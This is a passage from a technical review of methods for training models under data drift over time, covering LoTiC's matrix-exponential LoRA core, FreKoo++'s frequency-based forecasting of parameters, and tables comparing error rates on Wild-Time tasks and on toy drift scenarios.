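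This raised average accuracy over average-loss training from 88.5% to 96.0% on yearbook portraits, from 59.8% to 62.5% on satellite images and from 71.5% to 72.1% on HuffPost headlines. Most of the yearbook gain probably didn't come from forecasting, because DiWA, an existing averaging method that ignores dates, reached 95.4%. The tests didn't include Group DRO or a model updated period by period, so they don't overturn the finding that the latest model is hard to beat.

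### Learning the trend itself

Some methods go further and learn a rule for how a model should change. Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, do this for large pretrained models by restricting which parameters may move. Their method, LoTiC, builds on LoRA, a common technique that leaves a pretrained model fixed and trains a small correction to it, written as a product of two thin matrices, BA. LoTiC inserts a tiny square matrix between them:

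$$\Delta W(t) = B\,F_t\,A, \qquad F_t = e^{tM}.$$

B and A are the same in every period, and only the core $F_t$ changes. A single learned matrix M determines that change, so the user can compute the correction for any future date. This avoids much of the trouble with extrapolating whole networks, because every period shares the same coordinates.

LoTiC greatly reduced error on data with a known trend. Cai and colleagues rotated two crescent-shaped clouds of points by 18 degrees per period, trained on the first 15 positions and tested on the next five. With DistilBERT as the pretrained model, the error rate was 18.5% for average-loss training, 12.7% for training on the last period alone, and 0.6% for LoTiC. With an 8-billion-parameter model, LoTiC's error rate was 0.9%. On rotated handwritten digits, LoTiC cut the error rate from 20.0% to 8.6%.

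The study did not test worst-period training, which would have no guarantee here because a new angle is not a mixture of old ones. But the benchmark suits LoTiC unusually well, because a constant rotation is the kind of change that a matrix exponential describes, and few real trends are so regular.

The table shows error rates on later years of three Wild-Time tasks. Incremental fine-tuning updates the model on one period after another.

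| Task and pretrained model | Average-loss training | Incremental fine-tuning | LoTiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook, DINOv2-B | 13.8% | 11.7% | 9.3% |
| Yearbook, DINOv2-L | 12.5% | 10.9% | 6.1% |
| HuffPost, DistilBERT | 29.2% | 29.1% | 28.4% |
| HuffPost, Qwen3 | 30.7% | 31.8% | 27.9% |
| HuffPost, LLaMA-3 | 19.3% | 19.5% | 19.0% |
| arXiv, DistilBERT | 54.1% | 56.9% | 51.8% |
| arXiv, Qwen3 | 53.2% | 54.5% | 48.4% |
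| arXiv, LLaMA-3 | 43.5% | 41.8% | 42.6% |

LoTiC clearly helps on yearbook portraits, where fashions change gradually. On text, its gains range from almost nothing to nearly 5 points, and simple updating beat it in the last row. Updating did worse than average-loss training in four of the six text rows, unlike in the tests by Madaan and colleagues, so the value of updating depends on the model and the training set-up.

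On HuffPost, replacing DistilBERT with LLaMA-3 cut the error by ten points, far more than any method for handling drift did. The gain isn't purely generalisation to the future, because LLaMA-3 came out in 2024 and was probably trained on news from the test years, 2016 to 2018.

The form of the trend also affects accuracy. When a recurrent network rather than the matrix exponential generated the core, the yearbook error with DINOv2-B was 12.9%, higher than with incremental fine-tuning. Computing demands are less of an obstacle than they were. LoTiC adds at most 0.51% to the number of parameters that LoRA trains, while three older trend-learning methods ran out of memory on the larger models. On the two-crescent task, LoTiC took 82 seconds to train, compared with 10 for average-loss training and 150 to 580 for the older methods.

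When drift recurs, a rule for predicting it must be able to reverse direction. In *FreKoo++*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe the path of a model's parameters as a sum of waves, each with its own frequency and rate of growth or decay. The method projects slow, persistent waves into the future and freezes fast or short-lived ones at their last observed value, on the assumption that these are mostly noise. It also accepts periods of unequal length. They report better results than earlier trend-learning methods on both regularly and irregularly dated data.

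Their theory also shows that an error in an estimated frequency matters more the further ahead one forecasts. If a method estimates a 12-month cycle as 13 months, its forecast will be half a cycle out after six and a half years, predicting winter behaviour in summer. Errors in waves that grow over time are worse because they can increase exponentially, so the training objective penalises growth.

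### Matching the method to the drift

A small calculation shows why no single approach is best in every case. Suppose again that a model predicts one number, this time from the means of four past periods. Each figure is the squared distance between the prediction and the next period's mean. The first row gives expected values, assuming each past mean is estimated with an error variance of 1. The other rows ignore estimation error.

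| Drift | Past means, then the next | Average of all periods | Worst-period training | Latest period | Continuing the last change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0, 0, then 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1 | 5 |
| Steady | 0, 1, 2, 3, then 4 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Abrupt, then stable | 0, 0, 0, 3, then 3 | 5.06 | 2.25 | 0 | 9 |
| Return of a rare condition | 3, 0, 0, 0, then 3 | 5.06 | 2.25 | 9 | 9 |

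When drift is mild, the studies support ordinary training on plenty of historical data, tuned on dated validation sets. RIDER's formula supports the same approach when records are scarce. For steady drift, LoTiC's results support learning the trend if it is regular, while Madaan and colleagues favour using the latest model if it is irregular. After an abrupt change, the work on adaptive estimation supports using only as much history as still matches current data, though the taxi study indicates that the most relevant records may be older ones.

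Worst-period training has the lowest error of the four only in the last row. Even there, if the user can tell when the condition will return, seasonal weights are an alternative because they can favour the matching past periods. Yu and colleagues try to learn such cycles from the historical data. Worst-period training therefore remains useful for rare conditions that return without warning, such as epidemics.
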